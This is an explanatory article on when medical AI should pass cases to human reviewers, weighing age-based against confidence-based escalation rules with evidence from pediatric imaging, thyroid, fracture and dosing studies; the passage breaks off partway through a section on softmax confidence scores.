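# When medical AI should hand a case to a human: children's cases and low-confidence outputs

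## How medical AI outputs reach a human reviewer

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in information about a patient, such as an X-ray, blood results or a typed message, and does work a clinician would otherwise have to do. It might identify a suspected fracture, estimate the risk of sepsis, draft a report or decide to renew a prescription. Somebody has to decide which of these outputs a human checks before anyone acts on them. The software saves little time if clinicians check every output, but its mistakes go straight to patients if they check none. Outputs about children and outputs the model marks as uncertain are often suggested for closer review.

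### What the software puts out

Image readers label images. A fracture reader, for instance, draws a box on an X-ray where it detects a break and gives the finding a confidence score. *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection* (Altmann-Schneider, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared three such products on 3,414 X-rays of children's lower legs, forearms and elbows at a hospital in Zurich. One of them, BoneView, reports "negative" when its confidence in a fracture is below 50%, "doubt" between 50% and 90%, and "positive" above 90%. Signal readers label recordings. The program in *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support* (2021) assigned a sleep stage to each stretch of a night's recording, then highlighted the stretches where its probabilities were spread most evenly across the stages, for an expert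 to review.

Risk scores turn a patient's record into a single figure, such as the chance of heart disease. The risk is easy to confuse with the model's confidence. A risk of 3% is a fairly confident "no", while a risk near 50% leaves the question open. The figure itself may also be uncertain. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, trained 1,000 versions of a heart-disease model, each on a random resampling of the same dataset. Two patients had similar average risks, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation across the versions was 7.6 percentage points for the first patient and 15.3 for the second. They would flag the second patient for more information before a clinical decision.

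Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text, including replies to patients, visit notes and radiology reports. Their drafts can be close to human standard. In one large chest X-ray study covered by the 2026 review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, readers accepted 70.5% of AI-written preliminary reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. But the text usually comes without a measure of confidence in the technical sense, which is a number that the model gives, or that someone computes from its behavior, for how likely its output is to be correct. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that language models often present errors in a confident and convincing way, so tone is a poor guide to whether the text is correct.

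### Misses, false alarms and doubtful cases

Ziegner, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, ran RBfracture, another product in the Zurich comparison, on 1,672 X-ray studies of children in Leipzig, 767 of which showed at least one fracture. Its sensitivity, the share of studies with a fracture in which it found every fracture, was 92%, so it missed at least one (a false negative) in about 8 of every 100 such studies. Its specificity, the share of fracture-free studies that it correctly left unmarked, was 83%, so it raised a false alarm (a false positive) in about 17 of every 100 fracture-free studies.

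The accuracy of a medical AI depends partly on how its doubtful outputs are handled. On the Zurich elbow X-rays, RBfracture marked 179 findings as doubtful, and 96 of them were real fractures. Counting the doubtful findings as fractures gives a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 86.8%. Counting them as no fracture raises specificity to 98.7% but lowers sensitivity to 72.8%, because the 96 fractures are missed. A reviewer who can tell those 96 from the other 83 avoids this trade-off, which is the basic reason for sending uncertain outputs to a human.

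Handing off low-confidence cases works only if the model's confidence score is informative. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the outputs to which it gives 90% confidence are correct. BoneView's "doubt" band nominally runs from 50% to 90%, but only 44 of its 157 doubtful findings in children's elbows (28%) were fractures, so those scores were far too high if read as probabilities.

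### Three arrangements

**Review of every output.** In decision support, the software advises, and a clinician looks at each case and decides. Even software labelled autonomous can work this way. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a taxonomy for the codes that describe medical services, sorts software into assistive (it supplies data without interpreting them), augmentative (it derives a measure such as a risk score) and autonomous (it reaches its own interpretation). Autonomous software has three levels. At the lowest, a physician must still accept or reject each recommendation, so the software is decision support. At the middle level, a physician has a reasonable chance to stop an action before it happens. The software starts managing the patient by itself only at the highest level, where physicians oversee its performance.

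Having a human review every output has a known weakness called automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In Leipzig, three junior doctors read each X-ray before and after seeing the AI's marks. The marks led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. This was a net gain, but the abandoned right diagnoses are why AHRQ holds that merely keeping a human "in the loop" is not enough.

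In an **act-and-escalate** setup, the system acts on its own output in most cases and passes the rest to a human before anything is done. This handover is called escalation, and the share of cases the system handles without it is the automated share. If confidence triggers the handover, the threshold is the confidence level below which a case goes to a human. A system that acts unless it escalates is autonomous in the full sense.

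Software could report the chest X-rays it finds normal without a human reader and send the rest to radiologists. A false negative would be an abnormal film reported as normal, so developers set the threshold to make misses very rare. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies with sensitivity above 99% at such settings. Specificity was 28% to 67%, so radiologists would still read 33% to 72% of the normal films. UK law does not currently allow the practice because a human must sign off each report, but one product, from the company Oxipit, has a European CE mark for it.

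Utah is testing this arrangement on prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the company's AI question patients about a medicine they already take and send the renewal directly to a pharmacy. The AI must escalate when a case exceeds preset limits on complexity, when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also call in a physician. In the first stage, physicians approve every renewal for 250 patients. In the second, they review renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and from then on they check 5% to 10% a month. The office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed the pilot as still in its first stage after about three months, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside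 Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported the same after seven. The AI is meant to act on its own and escalate only some cases, but during those months physicians reviewed every output. In the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, which is roughly the share it would renew automatically if physicians no longer had to approve each one first.

Confidence matters most under act-and-escalate because nobody else looks at the case first. A badly calibrated confidence score may mislead a clinician who reviews every case, but that clinician still sees the patient's data. Under act-and-escalate, the score can determine whether any clinician sees the data. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's confidence the sole mechanism for bringing a clinician in. This fits the paper's survey, in which most prescribers would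 not permit autonomous prescribing without confidence-based escalation. In Utah, however, confidence is not the sole mechanism, because a pharmacist can object and fixed clinical rules also trigger review. Still, a confident error that breaks no rule passes through unseen, and it may stay unseen for some time. Nash and colleagues point out that once radiologists stop reporting the normal films, the usual audits of disagreements between readers are no longer available, and they suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample.

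When a system **abstains**, the model gives no output for the case or the system hides it, and the clinician works from the patient's data alone. In selective prediction, the model answers some cases and abstains on the rest. Kompa and colleagues describe this with two functions. For a patient *x*, *f*(*x*) is the prediction and *g*(*x*) measures how far to trust it. The system outputs *f*(*x*) if *g*(*x*) ≥ *h*, where *h* is the threshold, and abstains otherwise.

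One way to find *h* is to assign a penalty of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong answer, and some amount α in between to an abstention. If the model is right with probability *p*, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, so abstaining has the lower penalty whenever *p* is below 1 − α. With α at 0.1, the model should answer only when its confidence is at least 90%, again assuming its confidence is calibrated.

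An escalated case can reach the clinician with the model's output attached, while an abstention arrives without it. LaRocco and colleagues would choose between the two based on the source of the uncertainty. When the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it lies in the case itself and more training data would not remove it, they would show the clinician the competing options, such as two equally well-supported treatments. When it is epistemic, meaning the model lacks relevant data and more data would reduce it, they would show no recommendation, because the model has no sound basis for one and a clinician might follow it anyway.

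### One X-ray under each arrangement

Ziegner and colleagues show an X-ray of an 8-year-old girl's right foot with fractures in two of the long bones, the second and third metatarsals. The RBfracture software also marked three places where nothing was broken. Two of those marks carried a question mark, the software's sign for low confidence. The third had no question mark and was on a growth center of the fifth metatarsal, a normal feature in a child that can look like a break.

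When a doctor reviews every output, they see the film with all the AI's marks and have to reject three of them. Of those three, the one without a question mark is the most likely to mislead a beginner.

If the same software could book treatment by itself, this case would still go to a doctor first, because the question marks put it below the confidence threshold. A different child, with a healthy foot and only the confident mark on the growth center, would get no such check and might be treated for a fracture that isn't there. In Leipzig, 90% of the false alarms carried the low-confidence label, so a threshold would have caught those but missed the other 10%.

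If the system abstains, the doctor reads the girl's film with no marks on it. The growth center is not marked, but the doctor also gets no help with the two real fractures.

### Two triggers

A case can go to a human reviewer because of the patient's age or because the AI's output has low confidence. An age rule sends every case below a stated age to a human, whatever the model's confidence, usually because children's cases carry more risk. It needs only a date of birth, so it works even when the confidence score is uninformative, but it sends clinicians the obvious cases along with the hard ones. A confidence rule is more selective, but it depends on how reliable the score is.

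An age rule and a confidence rule can disagree about which cases need human review. If the age rule covers patients under 18 and the confidence rule covers outputs below 90% confidence, a 10-year-old's X-ray read with 97% confidence goes to a human only under the age rule. A 40-year-old's X-ray read with 60% confidence goes to a human only under the confidence rule. A hospital that adopts both rules has to specify whether meeting either one is enough. If it escalates only cases that meet both, it will miss confident errors about children, which the age rule is meant to catch.

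Some products already have both confidence markings and age limits. RBfracture marks its low-confidence findings, and Altmann-Schneider and colleagues list it as approved for fractures in patients over 2, but for dislocations and joint effusions (fluid in the joint) only in patients over 15. BoneView is also approved only for patients over 2, and the third product, Milvue Suite, has no age limit. Using the software on a patient below the approved age is outside its approved use, so these limits are closer to abstention than to a rule for escalating children's cases.

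### The 2021 proposal

Medical interest in the low-confidence trigger owes much to Kompa and colleagues, who asked in January 2021 that medical models be able to output "I don't know", much as physicians ask a colleague for a second opinion when a case is unusual. Four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016, which read images for diabetic eye disease, skin cancer, pneumonia and tuberculosis, could not abstain. Abstention was a much older idea outside medicine, and the paper's references on it go back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on machines that read printed characters. Kompa and colleagues used "abstain" more loosely than the definition above. The clinician could still see the output, and abstaining signalled that a human should look.

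Only some medical AI systems report how uncertain their outputs are. Fracture software does a version of this with its "doubt" bands. In February 2026, *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* repeated earlier calls for models to report uncertainty and noted that most current models still can't. In July 2026, the review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* found that most systems give a label or a probability without indicating how reliable it is.

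In their 2021 paper, Kompa and colleagues expected a properly calibrated model to report high uncertainty under distribution shift, when the patients it is used on differ from those it was trained on. Their example was a patient whose organs are mirrored left to right. A small child assessed by a model trained on adults is a more common case. If models reliably reported high uncertainty for such children, the confidence rule alone would pick up most of them, and an age rule would add little unless errors in children also did more harm. The paper also gave some reason to doubt that models would do this, citing a benchmark of deep learning models under shift in which one family of methods produced good uncertainty estimates only on the simple datasets.

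## Why children's cases are treated as higher risk

A rule that sends children's cases to a human rests on three claims: AI makes more errors on these cases, each error does more harm, and people are less likely to notice it. Any of these can be true without the others. A model that reads children's X-rays as well as adults' might still need closer review if its rare mistakes caused lifelong harm. Doctors might also spot a model's mistakes on children so easily that it is fairly safe despite making many of them. Researchers have often measured error rates on children, mostly in imaging, but they have measured harm and detection much less, so those two claims rest more on argument.

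### Bodies that change with age

A model trained on adults learns the normal range for adults, and a healthy child can fall outside it. Doctors judge heart size on a chest X-ray by dividing the width of the heart by the width of the chest. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2022) puts the upper limit of normal at 50% for adults and 60% for newborns, so a ratio of 55% indicates an enlarged heart in an adult but is normal in a newborn. Babies also have a large thymus, an immune organ behind the breastbone that shrinks with age, and its shadow can look like disease. Growing vertebrae are often slightly wedge-shaped, which suggests a fracture in an adult.

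Image quality differs too. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that small children move during scans and can't hold their breath when asked, which blurs the picture and makes the lungs look cloudier. Normal ranges for measurements such as heart rate also differ. A resting heart rate of 140 beats a minute is ordinary in a newborn but a warning sign in an adult, so a risk score with adult cut-offs would raise alarms about healthy babies.

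Shin and colleagues tested Lunit INSIGHT, a commercial chest X-ray reader developed and approved only for adults, on 2,273 X-rays of patients aged 18 and under at a South Korean hospital, and compared its findings with a pediatric radiologist's. The software was right on 87.5% of the X-rays, against the 97% to 99% that the vendor reports for adults. Misjudged heart size was one cause of the lower accuracy. The software flagged an enlarged heart on roughly 150 X-rays, and only 18 of those flags were correct.

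When heart size was excluded, the software was wrong on 238 X-rays, and 81.5% of these were of children aged 2 or younger, who accounted for a third of all the X-rays. The error rate was about 25% for these children and about 3% for older ones, which is close to the adult rate. In one 4-month-old girl, the software marked a normal thymus as diseased lung with a score of 88%, so a rule that refers low-confidence results to a human would probably not have caught the error. The radiologist saw the software's findings before settling on a diagnosis, which may have made the software seem somewhat more accurate than it was.

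Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, tested a later version of the same product on 958 children in Freiburg. They left out children under 2 because their anatomy and diseases differ so much. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the software gives a random abnormal X-ray a higher score than a random normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.91 at ages 2 to 6 and 0.96 at ages 7 to 14. The software found about the same share of abnormal X-rays in both groups (88% and 86%), but it raised more false alarms in the younger group, correctly clearing only 74% of normal X-rays, compared with 90% in the older group. The paper lists Lunit among its authors' affiliations, though it states that the company had no part in the study's design or analysis.

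One simple remedy is to change the score above which the software reports a finding, which the vendor sets at 15 out of 100 for adults. Agarwal and colleagues found that 44.5 worked best in Freiburg, where it raised specificity from 82% to 92% but lowered sensitivity from 87.5% to 80%. In South Korea, Shin, Han and colleagues instead lowered the threshold to between 6 and 14, depending on the finding, in *Optimizing adult-oriented artificial intelligence for pediatric chest radiographs by adjusting operating points*. The two teams optimized for different things, but the disagreement suggests that neither setting would suit a third hospital. Laborie and colleagues report that in children aged 2 and under, the software found only 60% of cases of pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) even at the adjusted setting, up from half at the adult one.

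### Other adult-trained imaging tools

Laborie and colleagues reviewed 20 studies that tested unmodified adult imaging AI on children. All but two found worse performance in children. The table shows some of their results. "Overlap" measures how well the software's outline of an organ matches an expert's, from 0% (no overlap) to 100% (identical).

| Task | Children's ages | Result in children | Result in adults |
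|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining lungs on X-rays (overlap) | Under 2 | 37% | 95% |
| Outlining lungs on X-rays (overlap) | 2 to 10 | 83% | 95% |
| Outlining lungs on X-rays (overlap) | 11 to 17 | 94% | 95% |
| Outlining organs on CT (overlap) | 0 to 2 | 7% to 65%, depending on the organ | 80% to 92% |
| Recognizing pneumonia on X-rays (AUC) | 1 to 5 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Finding lung nodules on CT, research model (sensitivity) | 4 to 17 | 53% | 96% |
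| Finding lung nodules on CT, commercial product (sensitivity) | 12 to 18 | 26% to 39% | 68% to 100% |
| Finding spinal fractures, commercial product (sensitivity) | 5 to 15 | 18% | Up to 94% |
| Outlining head and neck structures on CT | 1 to 17 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Lung outlining follows the same pattern as the chest X-ray reader, with very poor results in infants and near-adult results in teenagers, but nodule and spinal fracture detection do not. A 15-year-old's chest is nearly adult in shape, yet the commercial nodule finder missed most of the nodules in patients of about that age. Nodule size partly explains this. In the test of the research model, children's nodules averaged 5.4 millimeters across and adults' averaged 11.0. Excluding nodules smaller than the commercial product was built to find raised its sensitivity on the sharpest scans from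 39% to 68%, the bottom of the adult range. The spinal software had trouble telling natural wedging from mild fractures. A more detailed program from the same company found 80% of children's fractures overall but only 46% of the mild ones.

Using children's data fixed much of the problem where it was available. Adapting the lung-outlining model to children's chests raised its overlap in the under-2s from 37% to 86%. Organ-outlining models trained partly or wholly on children reached at least 78% for every organ in every age group. Most of the model's trouble with infants was therefore epistemic, meaning that it came from a gap in what the model had learned rather than from unreadable scans.

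These comparisons probably overstate the effect of age. Most imaging models lose accuracy at any new hospital, whatever the patients' ages, and many of the adult figures come from separate studies. Some groups were also tiny; the commercial nodule finder was tested on 30 teenagers. One brain-outlining model even scored higher on children aged 2 to 4 (82%) than on adults (72%), which reflects differences between the two sets of scans more than the patients' ages. Still, a fall from 95% to 37% is far too large for a change of hospital to explain.

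Rare diseases cause another kind of error. Agarwal and colleagues show the X-ray of a 10-year-old with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, in the first rib. The software marked the right place, with a score of 73%, but labeled it as three lung problems because bone cancer is not among the ten findings it can report. A radiologist who looks at the marked area will probably see the tumor. A system that acted on the label alone could send the child for pneumonia treatment.

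More training helps less here because there are very few cases to train on. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Pediatric Endocrine Tumors*, Kuhlen, Hellmann and colleagues (2026) looked for AI models covering five groups of tumors in hormone-producing tissue, and for three of the groups they found none developed specifically for children. One of the more developed models, for thyroid cancer, drew on a registry of 250 patients.

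### Two thyroid systems with opposite results

The most quoted figure in this debate may be the 36% specificity of a system trained on adults that assesses thyroid nodules, which are lumps in a gland in the neck. Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the label* says the system gives false positives nearly two-thirds of the time. The figure comes from *Thyroid Nodules on Ultrasound in Children and Young Adults* (Yang, Page and colleagues, 2023), which tested a Duke University algorithm on ultrasound images of 139 nodules, one per patient, of which 56 were cancerous. The algorithm cleared 30 of the 83 benign nodules and wrongly flagged the other 53. These false positives were nearly two-thirds of the benign nodules, but 38% of all nodules and about half of those the algorithm flagged.

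The algorithm also caught 49 of the 56 cancers. Three radiologists who judged the same images by overall impression caught about 33 on average, though they cleared about 66 of the benign nodules. The algorithm found about 16 more cancers than the average radiologist but raised about 36 more false alarms, each of which could lead to a needle biopsy. Yang and colleagues concluded that the algorithm might help doctors decide which children to biopsy. The 36% figure is therefore poor evidence that the algorithm was unsafe for these patients.

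This result is also weaker evidence about children than it looks. The patients were up to 21 years old, with a median age of 17.5, so infant anatomy explains little of it. In an earlier test on 99 adult nodules, the algorithm wrongly flagged 48% of the benign ones (a specificity of 52%), compared with 64% in the young patients, so most of the problem was already present in adults.

AI-Thyroid, another system trained on adults, did much better. Researchers tested it on 156 nodules in 128 patients under 18 (average age 15.5) at one hospital in South Korea and one in the United States. Laborie and colleagues report an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in adults, and a specificity of 80% to 92%. Kuhlen and colleagues add that AI-Thyroid outperformed the scoring systems radiologists normally use for thyroid nodules, but they criticize the study for not checking calibration or whether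 the system would have avoided any biopsies.

AI-Thyroid cleared benign nodules in teenagers more reliably than the Duke algorithm did in adults. Some of the difference may be due to settings, since a developer can always raise sensitivity by accepting more false alarms. But on this task, a reviewer would learn more from knowing which product a hospital uses than from knowing that the patient is 16.

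### Fracture detection in an emergency department

Deffaa, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, studied AI in clinical use with children at the university hospital in Leipzig. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Pediatric Fracture Detection and Diagnostic Revisions* (2026) describes the design and results. Between April and September 2025, junior doctors working out of hours assessed 667 patients aged 2 to 18 with suspected broken bones. On alternate days, they had Milvue software that classified each X-ray as definite fracture, possible fracture or no fracture. The study was quasi-randomized because AI access depended on the date rather than a random draw. Two senior pediatric radiologists reviewed every case the next day.

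The software had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 95% when measured against that review. These results are good for any age group, and better than RBfracture's in Ziegner and colleagues' Leipzig study.

The effect on patients was less clear. Without AI, the hospital had to call back 35 of 405 patients (8.6%) after a wrong first diagnosis, compared with 15 of 262 (5.7%) with AI. But these results are consistent with anything from a 63% reduction in recalls to a 19% increase. Technical failures also made the AI unavailable on about 16 days, and the researchers counted those patients in the group without it, which weakened the alternating design.

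The study is evidence against the idea that AI is generally unreliable on children, but it doesn't show that tools trained on adults work for them. Altmann-Schneider and colleagues list Milvue's fracture software as approved with no age limit, and the Leipzig version is called TechCare Kids. The study therefore shows what software meant for children can do, at least from the age of 2.

### Language models on children's cases

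Recent tests of language models on pediatric diagnosis give mixed results that depend heavily on the task. In *Large Language Models Perform at Chance Level* (Gillette, Lu and Heston, 2025), general-purpose models did no better than guessing when they sorted children's chest X-rays into bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and normal. Doctors also find it hard to tell bacterial from viral pneumonia on an X-ray, and newer models may do better.

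Working from text is easier. In *Fast, Accurate Assignment of Clinical Diagnoses From Patient Notes*, Martin, Payan and colleagues (2025) gave a customized version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the notes from children's first two days in intensive care, along with guidance on how their hospital diagnoses pneumonia. They reported that it identified bacterial pneumonia accurately. But the doctors who wrote those notes had already examined the children and recorded what they thought, so the model was extracting their judgment rather than replacing it.

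In September 2026, Lahut, Erdede and Sezer Yamanel published *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis*, which compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on written cases of children with rashes. Experts found most of the answers clinically acceptable, and no model was consistently better than the others. All three missed the diagnosis in at least one difficult case, and they recommend that a clinician verify the output, especially for uncommon conditions. Language models are known to be weak on rare conditions in patients of any age. In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) found them less accurate than older software built specifically for diagnosing rare diseases.

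These tests show that language models make mistakes on children's cases, but not that they make more mistakes on children than on adults, because none of the tests compared the children's cases with matched adult cases. That comparison has been made for imaging but not for language models.

### Why so few tools have evidence from children

Hospitals often cannot easily find out whether a product works on children. In *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 952 AI devices on the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) public list in November 2024. Only 42 (4.4%) had labels giving specific ages under 18, and just five distinct products were for children alone, the first from 2020. Another 102 had general labels such as "all ages". The statement of intended use did not mention age for 565 devices (nearly 60%).

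Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024), in *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted far more, with 149 of 876 devices (17%) labeled for children. Most of the difference seems to come from devices labeled for "all ages." Brewster and colleagues counted any device whose approval explicitly covered children, which would include most of these devices, while Zapotoczny and colleagues put them in a separate group. Adding the 102 devices in that group to the 42 labeled for children gives 144, nearly the same total. The remaining gap probably comes from borderline wording and the different dates of the two lists.

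A label that covers children doesn't mean anyone tested the device on them. Documents for 28 of Brewster's 149 devices (19%) reported children in the validation data, the cases a company uses to check a finished model. Documents for another 22 reported only adults, and those for the other 99 were unclear. The study did not count training data, so the share of models trained on children's data is unknown, although Boston Children's Hospital's *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven’t been tested in children* presents the 19% as devices developed with children's data. The evidence behind "all ages" labels looks especially thin. Zapotoczny and colleagues found a registered clinical trial for 6 of the 42 devices with specific pediatric ages and for none of the 102 with general labels.

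The word "pediatric" adds to the confusion because the FDA counts everyone under 22 as pediatric for medical devices, while doctors usually stop at 18. Of the 116 devices whose labels included some patients under 22, 74 were only for people aged 18 and over. A hospital that used the FDA's definition could end up with a "pediatric" tool that isn't labeled for anyone under 18.

The shortage of data on children has commercial, regulatory and medical causes. Florence Bourgeois, a co-author of the Brewster study, told Boston Children's Hospital that children are a small and mostly healthy part of the population, so companies can expect fewer sales, and that research on them costs more and is subject to more rules. Doctors also limit X-rays in children to spare them radiation, which leaves fewer images for training AI. Lunit trained its chest X-ray reader on 262,445 images of adults. NeoCLIP, a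 research project on newborns that Zapotoczny and colleagues cite as an example of what is possible, needed 16 years of records to collect just over 20,000 images. Several groups want clearer age labels, but those labels would still depend on someone gathering the evidence.

### Doses by weight

Many adult medicines come in a standard dose. A child's dose usually depends on body weight, so somebody has to do a calculation for each prescription, and each calculation is a chance to slip. Take a medicine given at 15 milligrams per kilogram and a baby who weighs 8 kilograms:

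8 kg × 15 mg/kg = 120 mg

Now suppose that someone enters the weight as 80 instead of 8.0:

80 kg × 15 mg/kg = 1,200 mg

The baby would get 150 milligrams per kilogram, ten times the intended dose. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error, because the multiplication is correct. A model's confidence might well be high, since its answer follows exactly from the weight it received. A safety limit designed for adults may not stop the dose either, because 1,200 milligrams is right for an 80-kilogram adult. A person or program would catch the error only by comparing the dose with the child's real weight, or the recorded weight with the child's age.

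Smaller errors are harder to notice. Eight kilograms is about 17.6 pounds. If someone types 17.6 into a field that expects kilograms, the calculated dose is 264 milligrams, which is a little over double the right dose but still looks reasonable for a small child.

Whether anyone notices a tenfold dosing error at the last step depends on the form of the medicine. With a syrup that contains 120 milligrams in 5 milliliters, the right dose is one teaspoon and the tenfold error is ten teaspoons, which would make most parents stop and ask. With a concentrated injection, the two doses might be 0.2 and 2 milliliters, a difference that is much easier to overlook in a syringe.

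Kuhlen and colleagues describe pilots of chatbots for families in pediatric care that block questions about dosing or treatment and pass them to a clinician. Escalating by topic in this way requires no age rule or confidence score. It makes sense here because a wrong dose can do harm within hours, while a short wait for a nurse usually does not.

### How much harm an error does

The usual argument for greater harm is that children have longer to live with an injury. A permanent injury may last 75 years in a 5-year-old but 10 in a 75-year-old. A Duke University thesis, *Machine Learning Methods for the Analysis of Thyroid Nodule Ultrasound Images*, similarly argues that untreated thyroid cancer has longer to affect a young patient. Children are also still growing, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can improve diagnosis of pediatric fractures* lists disturbed growth and stiff joints among the possible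 results of a missed fracture in a child.

This argument is sound for permanent harm, but many errors don't cause any. Of the 50 patients whom the Leipzig hospital called back after a wrong first diagnosis, nine needed a significant change of treatment, such as surgery or a different period in a cast. For the other 41, the mistake meant an extra trip. Senior radiologists caught these errors within a day, so the cases show only the harm from mistakes that are corrected quickly.

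The type of error also matters. Kuhlen and colleagues note that thyroid cancer spreads more often in children than in adults, yet very few children die of it. They describe the aim of treatment as controlling the cancer while sparing the child unnecessary damage from surgery and radioactive iodine. By that standard, an avoidable biopsy or operation is also a harm, so a model that flags every doubtful nodule isn't necessarily safer.

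None of this research measures how much harm an AI error does to a child compared with the same error in an adult. All 20 studies in Laborie and colleagues' review were retrospective, meaning the researchers ran the software on old images and no patient's care depended on the result. The claim that errors harm children more rests on reasoning about lifespan and growth, which is strong for brain injuries, growth damage and overdoses but weak for errors corrected within a week.

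### Whether anyone would notice

Patients catch some medical errors themselves. An adult with a missed fracture can come back and say that the wrist still hurts when they turn a key, but a baby can only cry, and babies cry for many reasons. Parents can notice and report some symptoms for the child. A 15-year-old can describe pain about as well as an adult, so the concern applies mainly to infants, toddlers and children with disabilities that affect speech.

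A human reviewer is a better safeguard on some tasks than on others. In Yang and colleagues' study, the three radiologists who judged thyroid nodules by overall impression found between 32% and 75% of the cancers. Their agreement was between 0.23 and 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A hospital that sent them the algorithm's doubtful cases would get quite different answers depending on which of them reviewed the case. When the same radiologists used a standard scoring system, agreement rose to around 0.6. Escalating thyroid nodule cases therefore probably does more good if the reviewer has explicit criteria to apply.

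Triage software sorts the queue of scans so that radiologists read the most urgent first. The American College of Radiology warned in 2022 that triage tools trained on adults could push important findings in children down the list because the software doesn't flag them as urgent. The scan would then be read late, with no wrong diagnosis to alert anyone to the error. Laborie and colleagues looked for published tests of triage tools on children and found none.

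An overall error rate can also hide errors on children. Suppose a hospital's AI chest X-ray reader errs on 3% of X-rays from most patients and 26% of those from children aged 2 and under, which is roughly what Shin and colleagues' figures imply. If those children account for 5% of the hospital's X-rays, the overall error rate is about 4%. A manager who checks only that rate would not see that the reader errs on about a quarter of the youngest children's X-rays. Reporting results by age group would reveal this, but only if the hospital X-rays enough small children to measure their error rate reliably.

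There are good reasons to expect reviewers to miss more AI errors in young children's cases than in adults', but the evidence is indirect. To test this directly, researchers could plant the same kinds of AI error in both groups' cases and compare how many errors reviewers catch in each.

### Patients who cannot consent

Another argument for human review concerns consent. A small child can't ask whether software read their scan or insist on a doctor, as an adult can, so someone else accepts the risk on the child's behalf. Many people think they should be more cautious when accepting a risk for a child than for themselves, and research rules reflect this idea by treating children as a vulnerable group. On this view, a child's case should go to a human even if the AI is as accurate on children as on adults.

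One objection is that parents already make this kind of decision about surgery and medicines, and it is not obvious why software should need a stricter standard. Another is that the principle applies to unconscious adults and people with advanced dementia as much as to children, and it fits a mature 17-year-old rather badly. Applied consistently, it supports a rule based on whether the patient can understand and agree, with age as a rough stand-in.

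Caution also has drawbacks for children. A four-hour review delays treatment by four hours, and research rules meant to protect children are part of the reason so few AI tools have been tested on them. Unlike a ban, human review at least lets a hospital use the tool and collect evidence about it.

Families in Leipzig seem comfortable with AI that assists doctors without replacing them. Of the 650 that answered the fracture study's survey, 82% had a positive view of AI as a support for doctors, but 61% said AI in medicine made them anxious. Only 13% expected it to replace doctors in the medium term. They were judging a system in which a doctor made every decision, so their approval doesn't extend to software that acts alone.

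### How far age predicts error

On chest X-rays, "aged 2 or under" predicts error much better than "pediatric" does. In Shin and colleagues' data, leaving heart size aside, sending all 759 X-rays from that age group to a radiologist would have caught about 194 errors, or one for every four X-rays. Extending the rule to age 18 would have added 1,514 X-rays and caught fewer than 50 more errors, or about one for every 32. A hospital short of radiologists would therefore get most of the benefit from the narrower rule. Going by the Freiburg results, the extra errors between ages 2 and 6 are mainly false alarms, so a doctor's review at those ages would spare some children unnecessary treatment but would not be compensating for a higher rate of missed disease.

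Software approved for children reads X-rays of broken arms and legs well from age 2 up. The evidence doesn't extend to younger children, whom the Leipzig studies did not include, and neither BoneView nor RBfracture is approved for them. The cut-off at 2 would be wrong for other tasks. Adult-trained tools for lung nodules and spinal fractures also failed in teenagers, so a rule for those tools has to cover everyone under 18. For thyroid nodules, the two systems differ so much that a hospital needs results for its own product. Nobody yet knows whether age predicts error in language models, because the tests lack adult cases for comparison.

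Weight is the best predictor of the correct dose. At 15 milligrams per kilogram, a 70-kilogram teenager should get 1,050 milligrams. A tenfold error would make that 10,500 milligrams, which most pharmacists would question on sight. The same error for an 8-kilogram baby produces 1,200 milligrams, which is an ordinary adult dose, so it is easier to miss.

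## How a model's confidence is measured and how well it predicts error

Age predicts error well for some tools and badly for others. A confidence rule instead uses a confidence score for each case. Developers can get that score in several ways, which may give different scores for the same output.

### Reading the model's probabilities

An image classifier first computes a raw score *z* for each label it can give. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

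probability of a label = exp(its *z*) ÷ the sum of exp(*z*) over all labels

Suppose a chest X-ray model scores pneumonia at 2, fluid at 1 and normal at 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model outputs "pneumonia" with a confidence of 0.67.

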